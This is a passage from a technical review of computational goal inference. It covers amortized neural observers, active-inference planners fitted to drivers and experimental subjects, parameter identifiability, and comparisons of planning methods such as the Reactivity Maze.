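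Akgül and colleagues also judge that active inference has not yet brought major practical gains over the best reinforcement learning. This is partly because of how it has been tested. Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026), in *JAXbounce*, point out that most active-inference agents run in very small environments, and that earlier studies of Pong used grids of 5 × 6 or 8 × 4 cells. Their benchmark is a version of Pong with continuous movement and noisy observations. It includes an agent that reads the screen with a trained encoder but still plans by brute force. At the largest settings, each decision takes 1.24 million predictions (400 random plans × 100 steps × 31 points representing the belief). The main experiments leave out the information term, so the benchmark mostly tests how well agents pursue a goal under noise.

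The useful lessons of deep active inference for goal inference are about speed. The two robots from 2025 take their goal as an image at run time, so an observer could reuse the same networks for different goals. None of these systems has shown that a network can decide how much to explore the way a person would.

### A trained planner inside Bayes' rule

*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to compute the actor's decision and ordinary Bayesian inference for everything else. The tasks are simple, such as reproducing a distance or throwing a ball at a target. The actor gets a noisy impression of the target, combines it with prior expectations, and chooses an action that allows for noise in its own movements. The researcher wants to infer the actor's expectations, noise and cost function. In all but a few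 cases, there is no formula for the best action, and calculating it numerically for every candidate set of parameters takes too long.

The network takes the parameters and the noisy impression and returns the best action. It can be trained without first calculating the correct actions. The program draws random parameters, lets the network choose an action, simulates the outcome many times, and adjusts the network to reduce the actor's average loss. Training took 10 minutes. Drawing 20,000 posterior samples for a typical set of 60 trials then took 10 seconds, partly because the network supplies gradients that guide the sampler.

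Where an exact formula for the best action exists, the network's posteriors closely matched those from the formula. Straub and colleagues still calculate a full posterior, so their method also revealed cases in which different combinations of expectations and costs explain the same behaviour.

These actors make one decision at a time and don't plan ahead. In the building, the network would have to learn from a planner that does. If the network needed 100,000 planner calls as training examples, generating them would take as many calls as direct inference on about 28 walks, at 3,600 calls per walk.

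The network's errors matter more than its speed. A tree search makes partly random errors, which tend to cancel out over many walks, but a network makes the same error every time the actor stands in the same cell with the same belief. Watching more walks therefore makes the observer more confident in a wrong conclusion. It helps to compare the network with the real planner in places where different goals lead to different moves, such as the corridor junctions and the cells around the noticeboard.

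### Training the observer on simulated people

To replace the observer's inference as well, the modeller trains a network on simulated actors whose goals are known:

1. The program draws a goal, an initial belief and a precision from the prior.
2. The actor's planner produces a walk of 20 moves.
3. The network takes the walk as input and returns a probability for each goal.
4. The program adjusts the network to reduce −ln q(g | a₁ … a₂₀), where q is the probability that it gave to the true goal g.

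Averaged over many walks, this loss equals

H(g | a₁ … a₂₀) + E[D[P(g | a₁ … a₂₀) ‖ q(g | a₁ … a₂₀)]]

The first term is the uncertainty about the goal that remains even for a perfect observer, and the network can't change it. The second is the gap between the exact posterior and the network's output. The loss is therefore lowest when the network returns the exact posterior, even though nobody has calculated that posterior for any walk. The training labels contain only the goal, so the network learns to average over beliefs and precision without any special treatment.

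This approach has an advantage with planners based on tree search, because the trained observer needs only walks, which any planner can produce, and not the planners' erratic action probabilities. The prior is also easy to change later. If object 1 becomes twice as popular, the observer doubles the network's probability for that goal and rescales the four probabilities to add up to one.

### When training pays

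Suppose the modeller simulates a million walks with a planner that looks six steps ahead. If each action has only one outcome, each planner call evaluates 5⁶ = 15,625 paths.

| | Planner calls | Paths evaluated | Time at a million paths per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct inference | 3,600 | 56 million | 56 seconds |
| A million simulated walks | 20 million | 310 billion | 3.6 days |

Dividing one total by the other shows that training saves computation after about 5,600 inferences. It would therefore waste computation for a psychologist with 200 recorded walks but save it for a system that monitors a busy building every day. Training can also be worthwhile with fewer inferences if answers are needed while the person is still walking, since the simulations can run in advance and on many processors at once.

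The length of the walk and the time per planner call appear in both totals and cancel out. The break-even point is therefore the number of simulated walks divided by the number of hypotheses, 1,000,000 / 180, or about 5,600 inferences. A deeper search leaves this point unchanged but lengthens the initial simulations, which would take about six years on the same machine at a depth of ten. More hypotheses lower the break-even point. With 540, it falls to about 1,900 inferences, provided that a million walks are still enough to train the network.

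The calculation also assumes that direct inference repeats every planner call, which a well-designed program would avoid. Merging the initial beliefs once the actor has read the noticeboard reduces the calls per walk to 1,584 and raises the break-even point to about 12,600. This building also has only 100 cells × 15 beliefs × 4 goals × 3 precisions = 18,000 different situations, and planning once for each takes less than five minutes. After that, direct inference only has to look up 3,600 numbers, which leaves nothing for a network to speed up. A trained observer makes sense when situations rarely repeat, as with many doors, several people or a different floor plan each time.

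### Language models as observers

A language model is already trained, so the observer doesn't have to simulate any walks to train it. In Ying, Truong and colleagues' system, the language model only writes the model, and a Boltzmann planner does the rest. A language model can also suggest likely goals for a planner to check, much as the model of letter sequences does in the word-stacking task.

*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) gives language models a larger role. The models estimate how probable each action is for a person with a given goal and belief, and the system combines these estimates step by step with Bayes' rule. The system has no explicit planner, so its predictions of how people act depend on what the language models learned in training. This may capture habits and social conventions that are missing from a Boltzmann planner. But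 the modeller can't set the precision or the search depth, and can't easily tell whether a surprising inference comes from the person's behaviour or from gaps in what the language models learned about floor plans.

Computing likelihoods with a language model can also be slow. At half a second per query, 3,600 likelihoods take half an hour. Having the model first narrow the list to ten hypotheses cuts this to 200 queries, which take under two minutes, but the model may leave out the true goal.

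### An agent's own networks as a model of others

An AI system that has learned to act already contains a planner. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) uses that planner as a starting point for understanding others. The idea comes from simulation theory in psychology, the view that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place. The system also has to work out which parts of the environment are agents. Most methods for inferring rewards skip this step because they start from a record of which agent took which action.

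The system starts with the networks of an agent trained on a different task. It then observes the environment and predicts the next state, assuming that an agent is acting. For each possible action, it predicts the result and estimates how much the agent would value it. A softmax turns these values into action probabilities, so the assumed agent is a Boltzmann planner with learned values. The system predicts the next state by averaging the results, weighted by these probabilities. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the actual next state, and penalizes spreading probability over many actions and moving the network's weights far from their starting values.

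In the experiment, the original agent had learned to collect three pieces of food on a 15 × 15 grid. The system then watched another agent that had learned to reach the lower-left edge, along with a decoy that wandered at random. Afterwards it played the edge game itself, using the values it had inferred. Averaged over five runs, it did far better than a random walk after 35 episodes and came close to the agent it had watched. To do that, it had to base its predictions on the purposeful agent rather than the decoy.

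Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that this is a small demonstration. Everything on the grid was visible, there was only one real agent, and that agent had the same kind of networks as the observer. They compare the system with a random walk and with the agent it watched, but not with an identical system that starts from untrained weights, so it is unclear how much the borrowed networks contributed.

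The method also returns one set of values rather than a probability for each goal, and it cannot represent a false belief about what is on the grid. More generally, a system that uses itself as the model of other people will tend to misjudge them where they differ from it. For example, a robot that never forgets where things are would be unlikely to predict that a person will check the noticeboard twice.

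### How trained observers go wrong

The most serious problem arises when a person behaves unlike any of the simulated actors. Suppose someone always stops at the coffee machine on the way to a room. In direct inference, all 180 hypotheses give this walk a very low probability, so the observer can notice that none of them fits. A trained observer loses this warning because it returns four probabilities that add up to one, however strange the walk is. If the detour happens to resemble the start of a walk to room 2, the network may assign 95% probability to the object there.

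Changes in the environment cause similar errors. Yokozawa and colleagues' robot succeeded in 75% of its normal trials but in only 37.5% of trials with unfamiliar stools in the room. When tested on a movement that its training data never paired with an empty pot, Fujii and Murata's network predicted a red ball that didn't exist. An observer trained on one floor plan could also make errors after someone moves the noticeboard. Training on thousands of random floor plans, with the plan as part of the input, should help, but it requires many more simulations.

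Trained observers can also be overconfident about ordinary walks, because a million training examples cover only a tiny fraction of the possible walks and the network may partly memorise those examples. The problem is worst for rare cases. If only one simulated actor in 200 has a particular false belief, 5,000 of the million examples show it, spread over all goals and precisions.

One remedy is to combine the network with the planner. The network picks, say, the five most likely combinations of goal, belief and precision, and the planner calculates how well each explains the walk. This takes 100 planner calls instead of 3,600. It also corrects the relative probabilities of the five and restores the warning, since a walk that all five explain badly deserves a closer look. It can't recover the true combination if the network left it out.

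### Checking the posteriors

Simulation-based calibration tests whether a posterior is as uncertain as it should be. For a continuous unknown, such as precision, it works as follows:

1. The program draws a true precision from the prior and simulates a walk.
2. The trained observer produces 99 samples from its posterior for that walk.
3. The program counts how many of the samples are below the true value, which gives a rank from 0 to 99.
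4. It repeats this for thousands of walks.

If the posteriors are right, the true value is another draw from the same distribution as the samples, so all 100 ranks should be equally common. If the observer is overconfident, the true value lies outside the range of the samples too often, so ranks near 0 and 99 are too common. Too many middle ranks mean the observer is underconfident, and a lopsided pattern means its estimates are too high or too low.

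Goals have no natural order, so the test for them is simpler. Among the simulated walks for which the observer gives a goal 90% probability, that goal should be correct 90% of the time. If it is correct in 850 out of 1,000 such walks, the shortfall is about five times what chance would typically produce. The modeller should run this test separately for different kinds of walk, because an observer that is too confident about people with false beliefs and too cautious about everyone else could still appear well calibrated across all walks combined.

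An observer that ignores the walk can still pass these calibration tests. If it always gives each of four equally common goals a 25% probability, it is well calibrated, because each goal is correct 25% of the time. The modeller therefore also needs to compare the trained observer with exact inference on cases small enough to solve, such as the 100-cell building. The modeller can use the stored table to calculate the exact posterior for a thousand new walks and measure how far the network's answers are from it, especially for detours to the noticeboard and confident walks to the wrong room. A network that fails here is unlikely to do better in a larger building, where nobody can check it this way.

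Both checks use simulated actors, so they can show only that the network has learned to invert the planner it was trained on. If people plan differently, the network can pass both checks and still infer their goals incorrectly.

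## Fitting an active-inference model to observed behaviour

So far the modeller has set the actor's preferences, precision and search depth by hand. Estimating them from real behaviour adds a third loop around the other two, because the observer must rerun the planner for each parameter setting it tries.

Suppose 50 volunteers each look for one object in the building. The experimenter tells them which object to fetch but not where it is, so the goal and initial belief are known. The experimenter must estimate how much people mind walking, how much they value information, and how precise they are. Trying ten values for each of these three parameters gives 1,000 settings, so 50 walks of 20 moves need a million planner calls. At a depth of six, with one outcome per action, this takes 4.3 hours at a million paths per second. Checking the method on 100 simulated data sets would take another 18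 days. Researchers have therefore inverted these models using very small tasks, simplified planners, or both.

### A driver model learned from traffic

Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, fitted an active-inference model to real drivers using drone footage of a 175-metre stretch of highway in China. They used 1,254 recordings of one car following another, averaging 14 seconds each, with ten readings per second.

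The modelled driver observes the distance to the car in front, the relative speed of the two cars, and how fast the image of the car in front is growing relative to its size. The researchers left out the driver's own speed because earlier networks with such inputs had learned to repeat the driver's last action. The driver chooses among 15 levels of acceleration. The observations depend on 20 hidden states, which are categories of traffic situation that the program learns during training. The program also learns how the states follow one another, which ones drivers prefer, and how far ahead drivers plan, up to 30 steps, or three seconds.

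With 15 actions, there are about 2 × 10³⁵ sequences of 30 steps. Wei and colleagues avoid them with an approximation called QMDP, which first calculates the expected free energy G of each action as if the driver could see the state, and then averages over the driver's belief b:

G(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) G(s, a)

The planner now needs a table for only 20 states. Computing the table backwards takes about 20 × 15 × 20 × 30 = 180,000 multiplications, and it can be reused for every moment of every recording until the parameters change. The whole calculation is differentiable. In each round of training, the program updates each driver's beliefs from the observations, plans, computes the probability of the accelerations the drivers chose, and uses the gradient to improve the parameters.

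QMDP assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action, so the actor never has a reason to detour to a noticeboard. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations weaken the model's handling of uncertainty, but argue that this matters little here because the inferred beliefs were nearly always close to certain. That seems fair for a driver with a clear view of the car ahead, but the approximation removed the part of active inference that most distinguishes it from other planners.

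*Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) presents a related driving model that keeps that part. It simulates drivers who pass an object that blocks their view, or who divide their attention between the road and a task such as texting. On a narrower lane, the simulated driver slows down and looks away for shorter periods, as people do. The researchers set the model's preferences by hand and compared the results with known patterns in human driving, without fitting the model to individual drivers.

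Wei and colleagues compared their active-inference model, which has 7,670 parameters, with three others. One is the Intelligent Driver Model, a six-parameter formula that moves a car towards a desired speed and gap. The other two are neural networks with 4,125 and 6,465 parameters, trained by behaviour cloning, which means copying people's actions directly.

On new cars in the same lanes, the active-inference model predicted acceleration more accurately than the formula and both networks. On cars in the opposite lanes, where traffic was faster and less dense, it was more accurate than the formula and about as accurate as the networks. Each model also controlled a simulated car behind a recording of the real car in front. In the same lanes, all four typically stayed within 1.8 to 2.8 metres of the real driver's position. The simpler network came closest, followed by the active-inference model.

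The active-inference model hit the car in front more often than the simpler network or the formula, which never did. Its crash rate varied a lot across 15 training runs, although the best runs had a rate of 1% or less. No model crashed in the opposite lanes.

The model's structure helped explain one of these crashes. The simulated driver started braking correctly, but its belief stopped responding as the car in front loomed larger, because the recordings contained no crashes and none of the 20 learned categories covered such a situation. Wei and colleagues then kept the learned preferences but replaced the learned model of traffic with simple physics and used a different planner. This version avoided all the crashes but strayed far from the real driver's path more often.

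The fitted preferences are also plausible. Drivers prefer a steady gap of about 18 metres. But one set of parameters describes all the drivers, so an observer would still have to infer separately whether a particular driver was in a hurry.

### Learning preferences from an expert

Another way to reduce the computation is to learn preferences without running a planner. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) trains a network on pairs of consecutive observations from an expert to estimate the probability of the expert's next observation. The method treats likely observations as preferred ones. An agent then learns to act using the logarithm of this probability plus an information-gain term as its reward.

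Preferences that depend on the current situation are useful when reaching a goal requires first moving away from it. In Mountain Car, the car has to back away from the summit to gain speed, so a fixed preference for being near the summit discourages a necessary move. With 5,000 pairs of observations, Shin and colleagues' agent learned better from the expert's preferences than from hand-written ones. Their method did better than maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in both tasks where they compared the two. Behaviour cloning did about as well as their method in Mountain Car and better at balancing a pole. The information term made little difference, and may have slowed early learning in the pole task.

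These learned preferences are seriously limited for goal inference because they contain the expert's route as well as the goal. In the building, the network would learn that people in a given corridor "prefer" to be one cell further east. If someone moved the object, the learned preference would still be for the cell to the east. The method does not have to search for the goal behind a plan because it treats each step of the plan as a goal.

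### Fitting models in psychiatry

Computational psychiatry uses models of behaviour to describe how patients differ from other people. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* (Schwartenbeck and Friston, 2016) explains how to do this with active inference, using a T-shaped maze with a cue, like the one in the rat simulation described earlier. The task has eight hidden states, four actions and two moves per trial, so there are at most 16 action sequences to score. An experiment has 128 trials.

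The program estimates the strength of the subject's preferences and the subject's prior expectation about precision. In this version the actor adjusts its precision as it acts, so the observer infers the precision it started with. A gradient search converged after 13 rounds. Schwartenbeck and Friston then simulated two groups of eight subjects with different precision priors. The fits recovered the difference between the groups, and estimates from the other subjects were enough to predict a left-out subject's group. All 16 subjects were simulated with the model being fitted, so the example shows that the procedure works when its assumptions are true.

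Recent studies of parameter recovery give a mixed picture:

- *When Feedback Matters*, a study of memory for spoken and written words, tested 81 combinations of two parameters with sequences of 90 trials. The correlation between true and recovered values was about 0.96 for both.
- *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) found good recovery when simulated people chose their actions with little noise, but recovery broke down at high noise.
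- *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) used 23 simulated data sets per model, to match its 23 participants. When the data came from the fullest active-inference model, the comparison often chose a simpler version instead.

These tasks have few parameters and repeat the same kind of choice dozens of times. One person's 20 moves through a building provide much less evidence. Estimating how many extra steps someone would take to gain a nat of information, for instance, requires data from many detours. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* fits this kind of parameter by giving each participant separate weights for the terms of expected free energy.

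### Tracking a partner without rerunning its planner

Fitting matters more when the observer must also respond to the person it is watching. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of this kind as a step towards aligning artificial agents with human values. Its agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

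An agent's concern for its partner is a number λ between 0 and 1:

G(a) = (1 − λ) G_self(a) + λ G_other(a)

Here G_self and G_other are the two players' expected payoffs with the sign reversed. When the agent is also learning about its partner, it adds a bonus for information about how much the partner cares.

A full inversion would rerun the partner's planning for every hypothesis, as in the two-agent tree described earlier. Albarracin and colleagues instead use particles, each with four numbers describing a possible partner: a general tendency to cooperate (α), a tendency to reciprocate (ρ), precision (β) and concern for others (λⱼ). Each particle predicts the partner's next move with one formula:

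P(cooperate) = σ(β(α + ρf + 5λⱼ − p − 1))

The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The term f is +1 if the agent cooperated in the previous round and −1 if it defected, and p is the partner's estimate of the probability that the agent will cooperate. The last three terms, 5λⱼ − p − 1, come from the payoffs. If the partner cooperates instead of defecting, it loses 1 + p points on average and the agent gains 4 − p. Their sum is the agent's gain weighted by λⱼ minus the partner's loss weighted by 1 − λⱼ.

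After each round, the program multiplies every particle's weight by the probability that particle gave to the partner's actual move. With 1,000 particles, a game of 100 rounds takes only 100,000 evaluations of the formula. While the particles' predictions still differ, the agent relies more on a simpler prediction from the payoffs and the history of play.

The agent plans its own moves by scoring all 2ᴴ sequences of cooperating and defecting over a horizon of H rounds, which is eight sequences for three rounds and about a million for 20. Most of the experiments use a horizon of one round, so the agent compares only two actions.

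When two agents had no concern for each other, they never cooperated in the same round, whether or not they used the particles to predict each other. Two agents with λ = 0.6 and the same prediction method both cooperated in 95% of rounds. Albarracin and colleagues conclude that better prediction doesn't produce cooperation unless the agent also values what happens to its partner. Against a partner that always defects, an agent with λ = 0.6 that couldn't reduce its concern predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating and earned nothing.

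The result about prediction follows almost directly from the design. These agents planned only one round ahead, and defecting scores more in a single round whatever the partner does, so predicting the partner better doesn't help a purely selfish agent. A selfish agent that planned two rounds ahead might cooperate with a partner that copies its previous move. If the partner starts by cooperating, cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8 points, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. In the paper's test of planning depth, an agent with λ = 0.3 cooperated with such a partner 47% of the time when it planned one round ahead and 95% when it planned two. The experiments support the distinction between predicting and caring, but don't show that prediction is useless to selfish agents in general.

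For goal inference, the response rule is a fast substitute for the partner's planner, but it works because the partner has only two actions and the payoffs are known. No similarly simple formula predicts where someone will walk in an unfamiliar building.

### Different explanations for the same actions

The response rule also depends on the partner's general tendency to cooperate (α) and its concern for others (λⱼ) only through the sum α + 5λⱼ, so no amount of data can separate the two. For example, a partner with α = 1 and λⱼ = 0 behaves exactly like one with α = 0 and λⱼ = 0.2. If the observer favours one explanation, that preference comes entirely from its prior.

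Parameters are identifiable if different values predict different behaviour. Wei and colleagues call the parameters of their driver model "fundamentally unidentifiable", because a driver who follows closely may want a small gap or may expect the gap to grow. They address this by favouring beliefs that accurately predict what drivers see next. This preference rules out absurd beliefs, but it is a milder form of economists' rational-expectations assumption. If someone in the building walks confidently to the wrong room, it would count against the false belief that explains why.

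*Cognitive effort and active inference* reports the same difficulty in a model of demanding mental tasks, where different combinations of prior beliefs led to the same behaviour. A prior over the parameters gives a unique answer, though not always the correct one.

Preferences and precision are also hard to separate, because β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the preferences. In active inference, however, information gain has a fixed weight inside G, so doubling every preference and halving β also halves the influence of information. An observer can therefore distinguish a change in preferences from a change in precision only using walks in which there is something to learn, such as those with a detour to the noticeboard.

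Depth can turn into precision too. Albarracin and colleagues point out that many implementations divide a plan's expected free energy by the horizon H. Suppose the predicted response of the partner is the same for every plan. The score of a plan is then a sum in which each action contributes separately:

G(a₁ … a_H) = g₁(a₁) + … + g_H(a_H)

After division by H, the probability of the plan is a product:

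P(a₁ … a_H) ∝ exp(−β g₁(a₁)/H) × … × exp(−β g_H(a_H)/H)

To get the probability of the first action, the observer adds up all plans that begin with it. The later factors add up to the same number whatever the first action is, so they cancel:

P(a₁) ∝ exp(−(β/H) g₁(a₁))

This is a one-step planner with precision β/H. If one of two actions is better by 1 and β = 4, the actor picks it 98% of the time at H = 1 but only 73% of the time at H = 4. Looking further ahead only makes the actor more erratic. Without the division, depth has no effect in this case, so we can't infer it from behaviour. Albarracin and colleagues avoid both problems by leaving out the division and letting the predicted response depend on the agent's earlier moves in the plan. In the building, the first step changes where the second one starts, so the equivalence to a one-step planner isn't exact, but dividing by H would still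 make far-sighted actors look careless.

The form of the preferences can also make an agent seem to plan further ahead than it does. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, found that agents in a grid world performed best when their preferences included intermediate goals. An observer who sees someone go around a barrier without hesitation may therefore conclude either that the person plans far ahead or that the person has learned to prefer the cells along the way.

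Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, inferred rewards and planning depth together from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Depth is a hidden variable, like the latent inference budgets described earlier, but it can change from one situation to the next. The program trains one policy for each of four depths, all with the same reward, and then learns how to mix the policies.

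| Method | Actions predicted, road crossing | Actions predicted, highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited planning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The reward hardly depended on the assumption about depth. Correlations between the rewards from the first two methods were about 0.75 and 0.86 in the two tasks, nearly as high as those between training runs of the same method. Depth was harder to estimate. With the policies held fixed, the researchers could use simulated behaviour to recover the ranking of people by the change in their depth near another vehicle (correlation 0.90). But when they retrained the whole system on the highway data, the estimates of this change agreed only weakly between runs (0.17 to 0.28).

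Kim and colleagues also cite *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), which shows more generally that many pairs of reward function and planning process can produce the same behaviour. Preferring the simplest pair is little help in choosing between them. For example, someone who walks to room 3 may want the object there and plan well, or they may want to avoid it and always choose the action that is worst by their own standards. The second explanation is almost as simple as the first, because it only adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner, and it predicts the same walk in every possible building.

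The best reply is probably to accept the result and rule out such planners in advance, as every method in this field does. The result applies fully only to an observer who considers every conceivable planner, and experiments can help an observer choose among a few plausible ones. People can also say what they were looking for, but an observer who believes them is making another assumption, about how reports relate to preferences.

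### How to fit and test a model

A modeller who wants to fit an active-inference planner to people in the building can work through four steps.

1. **Simulate.** The program generates walks with known parameters, and the modeller checks that changing each parameter changes the walks. If it doesn't, no fit can recover that parameter.
2. **Recover the parameters.** The program fits the simulated walks as if they were real and compares the estimates with the true values. The simulated data should have the same number of people and moves as the real experiment, and the program should refit everything that it will fit to the real data. Kim and colleagues' results show how reassuring a test can look when part of the model stays fixed.
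3. **Compare models on held-out data.** The modeller fits several planners to some of the walks and tests them on others, preferably in floor plans that the fitting program hasn't seen. Kim and colleagues held out eight of 40 road maps and four of 22 traffic scenarios.
4. **Vary the environment.** If two explanations still fit equally well, the modeller looks for a change to the building that would make them predict different walks.

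For the second step, *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) recommends an exhaustive search over a grid of parameter values, first coarse and then fine. The search takes more computation than following a gradient but is less likely to stop at a poor solution. The model also fixes some parameters in advance to remove combinations that can't affect behaviour. If even a coarse grid takes too long, an amortized posterior can fit each simulated data set in a single network evaluation.

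The comparison should include planners from outside active inference. *Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles* also fitted three active-inference models to simulated agents that learned by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and none of the three fitted well. If people behaved like those agents, a comparison of only these three models would still rank one of them best. A network trained to copy actions is also a useful benchmark because it shows how predictable the behaviour is. If it predicts much better than the planners, as it did in Kim and colleagues' highway study, all the planners are missing something.

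The last step matters because more data of the same kind may not help. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) distinguishes practical identifiability, which improves with more data, from structural identifiability, which depends on the set of models and on the situations in which people act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, changing the payoffs separates the two partners who previously looked the same under the response rule. If two cooperators still get 3 points each, but two defectors now get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 1, the payoff part of the rule becomes 3λⱼ − 1. With β = 4 and no reciprocity, the partner with a habit of cooperating then cooperates half the time, and the partner with some concern for others cooperates 17% of the time.

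The building allows similar experiments:

| Change | Explanations it can separate |
|---|---|
| Cover the noticeboard and tell people it is covered | Seeking information, or walking that way from habit |
| Tell people where the object is | A false belief, or an unexpected goal |
| Move the noticeboard further away | Valuing information highly, or choosing carelessly |
| Open a shortcut that pays off only after several steps | Planning a few steps ahead, or planning further with more random errors |

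## Checking that the cheaper model still behaves like a person

Most ways of reducing computation change the modelled actor a little, so the modeller has to check whether the change matters. Two possible standards are matching behaviour and matching inferences, and a planner can meet either without meeting the other. Behaviour matches if the approximate planner makes the same moves as the full planner with about the same probabilities. Inferences match if an observer using the approximate planner assigns about the same probability to each goal as one using the full planner.

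Suppose the cheaper planner gives the same probabilities as the full one for 19 of the 20 moves in a walk. They differ on the remaining move, where the routes to rooms 2 and 3 split and the actor turns towards room 3. The full planner gives this turn a probability of 0.8 if the actor wants the object in room 3 and 0.1 if the actor wants the one in room 2. The cheaper planner gives it 0.45 in both cases. If the other moves fit both goals equally well, this turn is the only evidence about the goal, so the full planner makes the observer 89% confident in room 3, while the cheaper one leaves the two goals equally likely.

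Pruning can do more damage and be harder to notice. If the full planner makes a certain turn 1% of the time and the pruned planner never makes it, 99 of 100 simulated walks will show no difference. But when a real person makes that turn, the observer permanently rules out the person's true goal.

Two planners can also lead to the same inferences when their actors behave differently. For example, the full planner's actor might never pause, while the cheaper planner's actor stands still half the time, whatever its goal, but otherwise moves in the same way. The second actor takes twice as long on average to get anywhere. Under the cheaper planner, each of the 20 observed moves is half as probable for every hypothesis, so this factor cancels when the observer divides by the total, and the posterior stays exactly the same. The cheaper planner therefore works equally well for inferring the goal,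 but a robot couldn't rely on it to predict when the person will reach the door.

A simplified planner can also distort what the observer concludes about a person's preferences. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) describes two active-inference models of someone judging the average height of bars in a chart. The "slow" model stores the individual heights, and the "fast" one stores only an average. A correct answer is worth 12 and a wrong one −80, so on those values alone, answering is worthwhile only for someone at least 87% sure. In one example, the fast model answered too early, while the slow one kept looking and found the right average. An observer using the slow model would struggle to explain the early answer and might conclude that the person doesn't much mind being wrong.

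### The Reactivity Maze

*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, July 2026) contains the most informative comparison of planners on the behavioural standard. Its Reactivity Maze separates seeking information from making plans that depend on what the agent finds, two abilities that usually appear together.

The maze has five places in a ring, a cue, and a "safe sink" that the agent can never leave. The goal is one of two places in the ring, and only the cue shows which. A knob with settings from 0 to 4 controls how reliably the agent moves. At 4, the agent always reaches the place it chose. Each notch below 4 adds 25 percentage points to the chance that it drops into the sink instead. The agent can move up to four places round the ring, stay put, turn the knob up or down, or visit the cue. Visiting the cue takes a step, and the planners start with a slight bias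 against it. When the agent leaves the cue, it lands at random in one of the five places in the ring.

The reward comes only at the end:

- 1 for the right place with the knob at 4
- −1 for any other place in the ring with the knob at 4
- 0.33 for the sink
- −0.33 for ending outside the sink with the knob below 4

With the knob at 4, the best plan is to read the cue, see where one lands, and then move the right number of places, which always earns 1. No fixed sequence of actions can express this plan, because the last move depends on the landing place. The sequence "visit the cue, leave, move two places" reaches the goal one time in five, for an average reward of −0.6, which is worse than the certain 0.33 from the sink.

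Nuijten and de Vries ran six methods for 100 episodes each. Every method planned three steps ahead and replanned after each real step, for at most five steps per episode. Three of the methods adjust a joint posterior over future states and actions, as the variational planner described earlier does, so later actions can depend on where the agent ends up. A fourth has the same objective as the best of those three, but its posterior is factorised, so future actions must be independent of future states and of which goal is right.

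| Method | Read the cue | Best outcome | Ended in the sink | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint posterior, assuming success | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Joint posterior, corrected for assumed good luck | 0% | 44% | 0% | −0.12 |
| Joint posterior with epistemic priors | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0.97 |
| Factorised posterior with epistemic priors | 100% | 1% | 43% | −0.06 |
| Fixed sequences scored by expected free energy | 55% | 12% | 46% | 0.07 |
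| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 95% | 0% | 0.93 |

The factorised posterior is the most useful cautionary example. Its agent read the cue in every episode but reached the best outcome only once. Its mean reward implies that most episodes that ended neither at the goal nor in the sink ended with the knob turned down, partway to a safe finish. An approximation can therefore preserve an agent's curiosity but not its ability to plan around what it might learn. Checking only whether the agent visits the cue would miss this problem.

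The experiment also shows that neither ability requires a search tree. The joint posterior with epistemic priors did about as well as sophisticated inference, and the gap between 98% and 95% could easily be due to chance over 100 episodes. Nuijten and de Vries don't claim that their method needs less computation, and it ran 1,000 rounds of optimisation at every step.

The 12% for fixed sequences is less reliable. In an earlier experiment on nearly the same maze, from *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, the same method succeeded 61% of the time and its agent read the cue in 66% of episodes. The 61% is easier to understand, because once the agent has read the cue and landed, a single known move takes it to the goal, and an agent that plans again at that point should find that move. The newer version slightly reduced the penalty for reading the cue, which should have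 helped. The low score may therefore be partly due to the software settings, and the same could be true of the factorised posterior's result. Fixed sequences did worse than sophisticated inference in both experiments, but it is unclear how much of the gap is inherent to the method.

The results for the two methods without epistemic priors don't show that an actor who cares only about reward would ignore cues. An exact reward-only planner over belief states would read this cue, because reading it leads to a reward of 1 and the sink gives 0.33. The corrected method guessed instead, and got less reward than it would have in the sink. This is probably because its plans let later actions depend on the right goal whether or not the agent has read the cue, so reading it seems to add nothing. The maze shows what this family of planners needs in order to seek information, but not that people who read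 noticeboards must value information for its own sake.

An easier task would have hidden all these differences. In the earlier paper's T-shaped maze, where moves never go wrong, agents using fixed sequences, sophisticated inference or the joint posterior with epistemic priors read the cue and reached the reward in all 200 episodes. The building is also a weak test of these differences, because moves along its corridors never go wrong.

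### How far ahead people plan

So far the full planner has been the reference, which makes sense only if it resembles people. Estimates of how far people look ahead range from one to eight steps, depending on the task and how well they know it.

The low estimate comes from beginners. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play unfamiliar board games, all variations on getting several pieces in a row. Their "Intuitive Gamer" model scores each possible move by how far the resulting board advances the player's own line or blocks the opponent's, then chooses by a softmax, without simulating the opponent's reply. Over 9,892 moves, it assigned people's choices about 1.7 times the probability, on average, that a model searching roughly five moves deep did. It was also the best single explanation of play in 37 of 41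 games.

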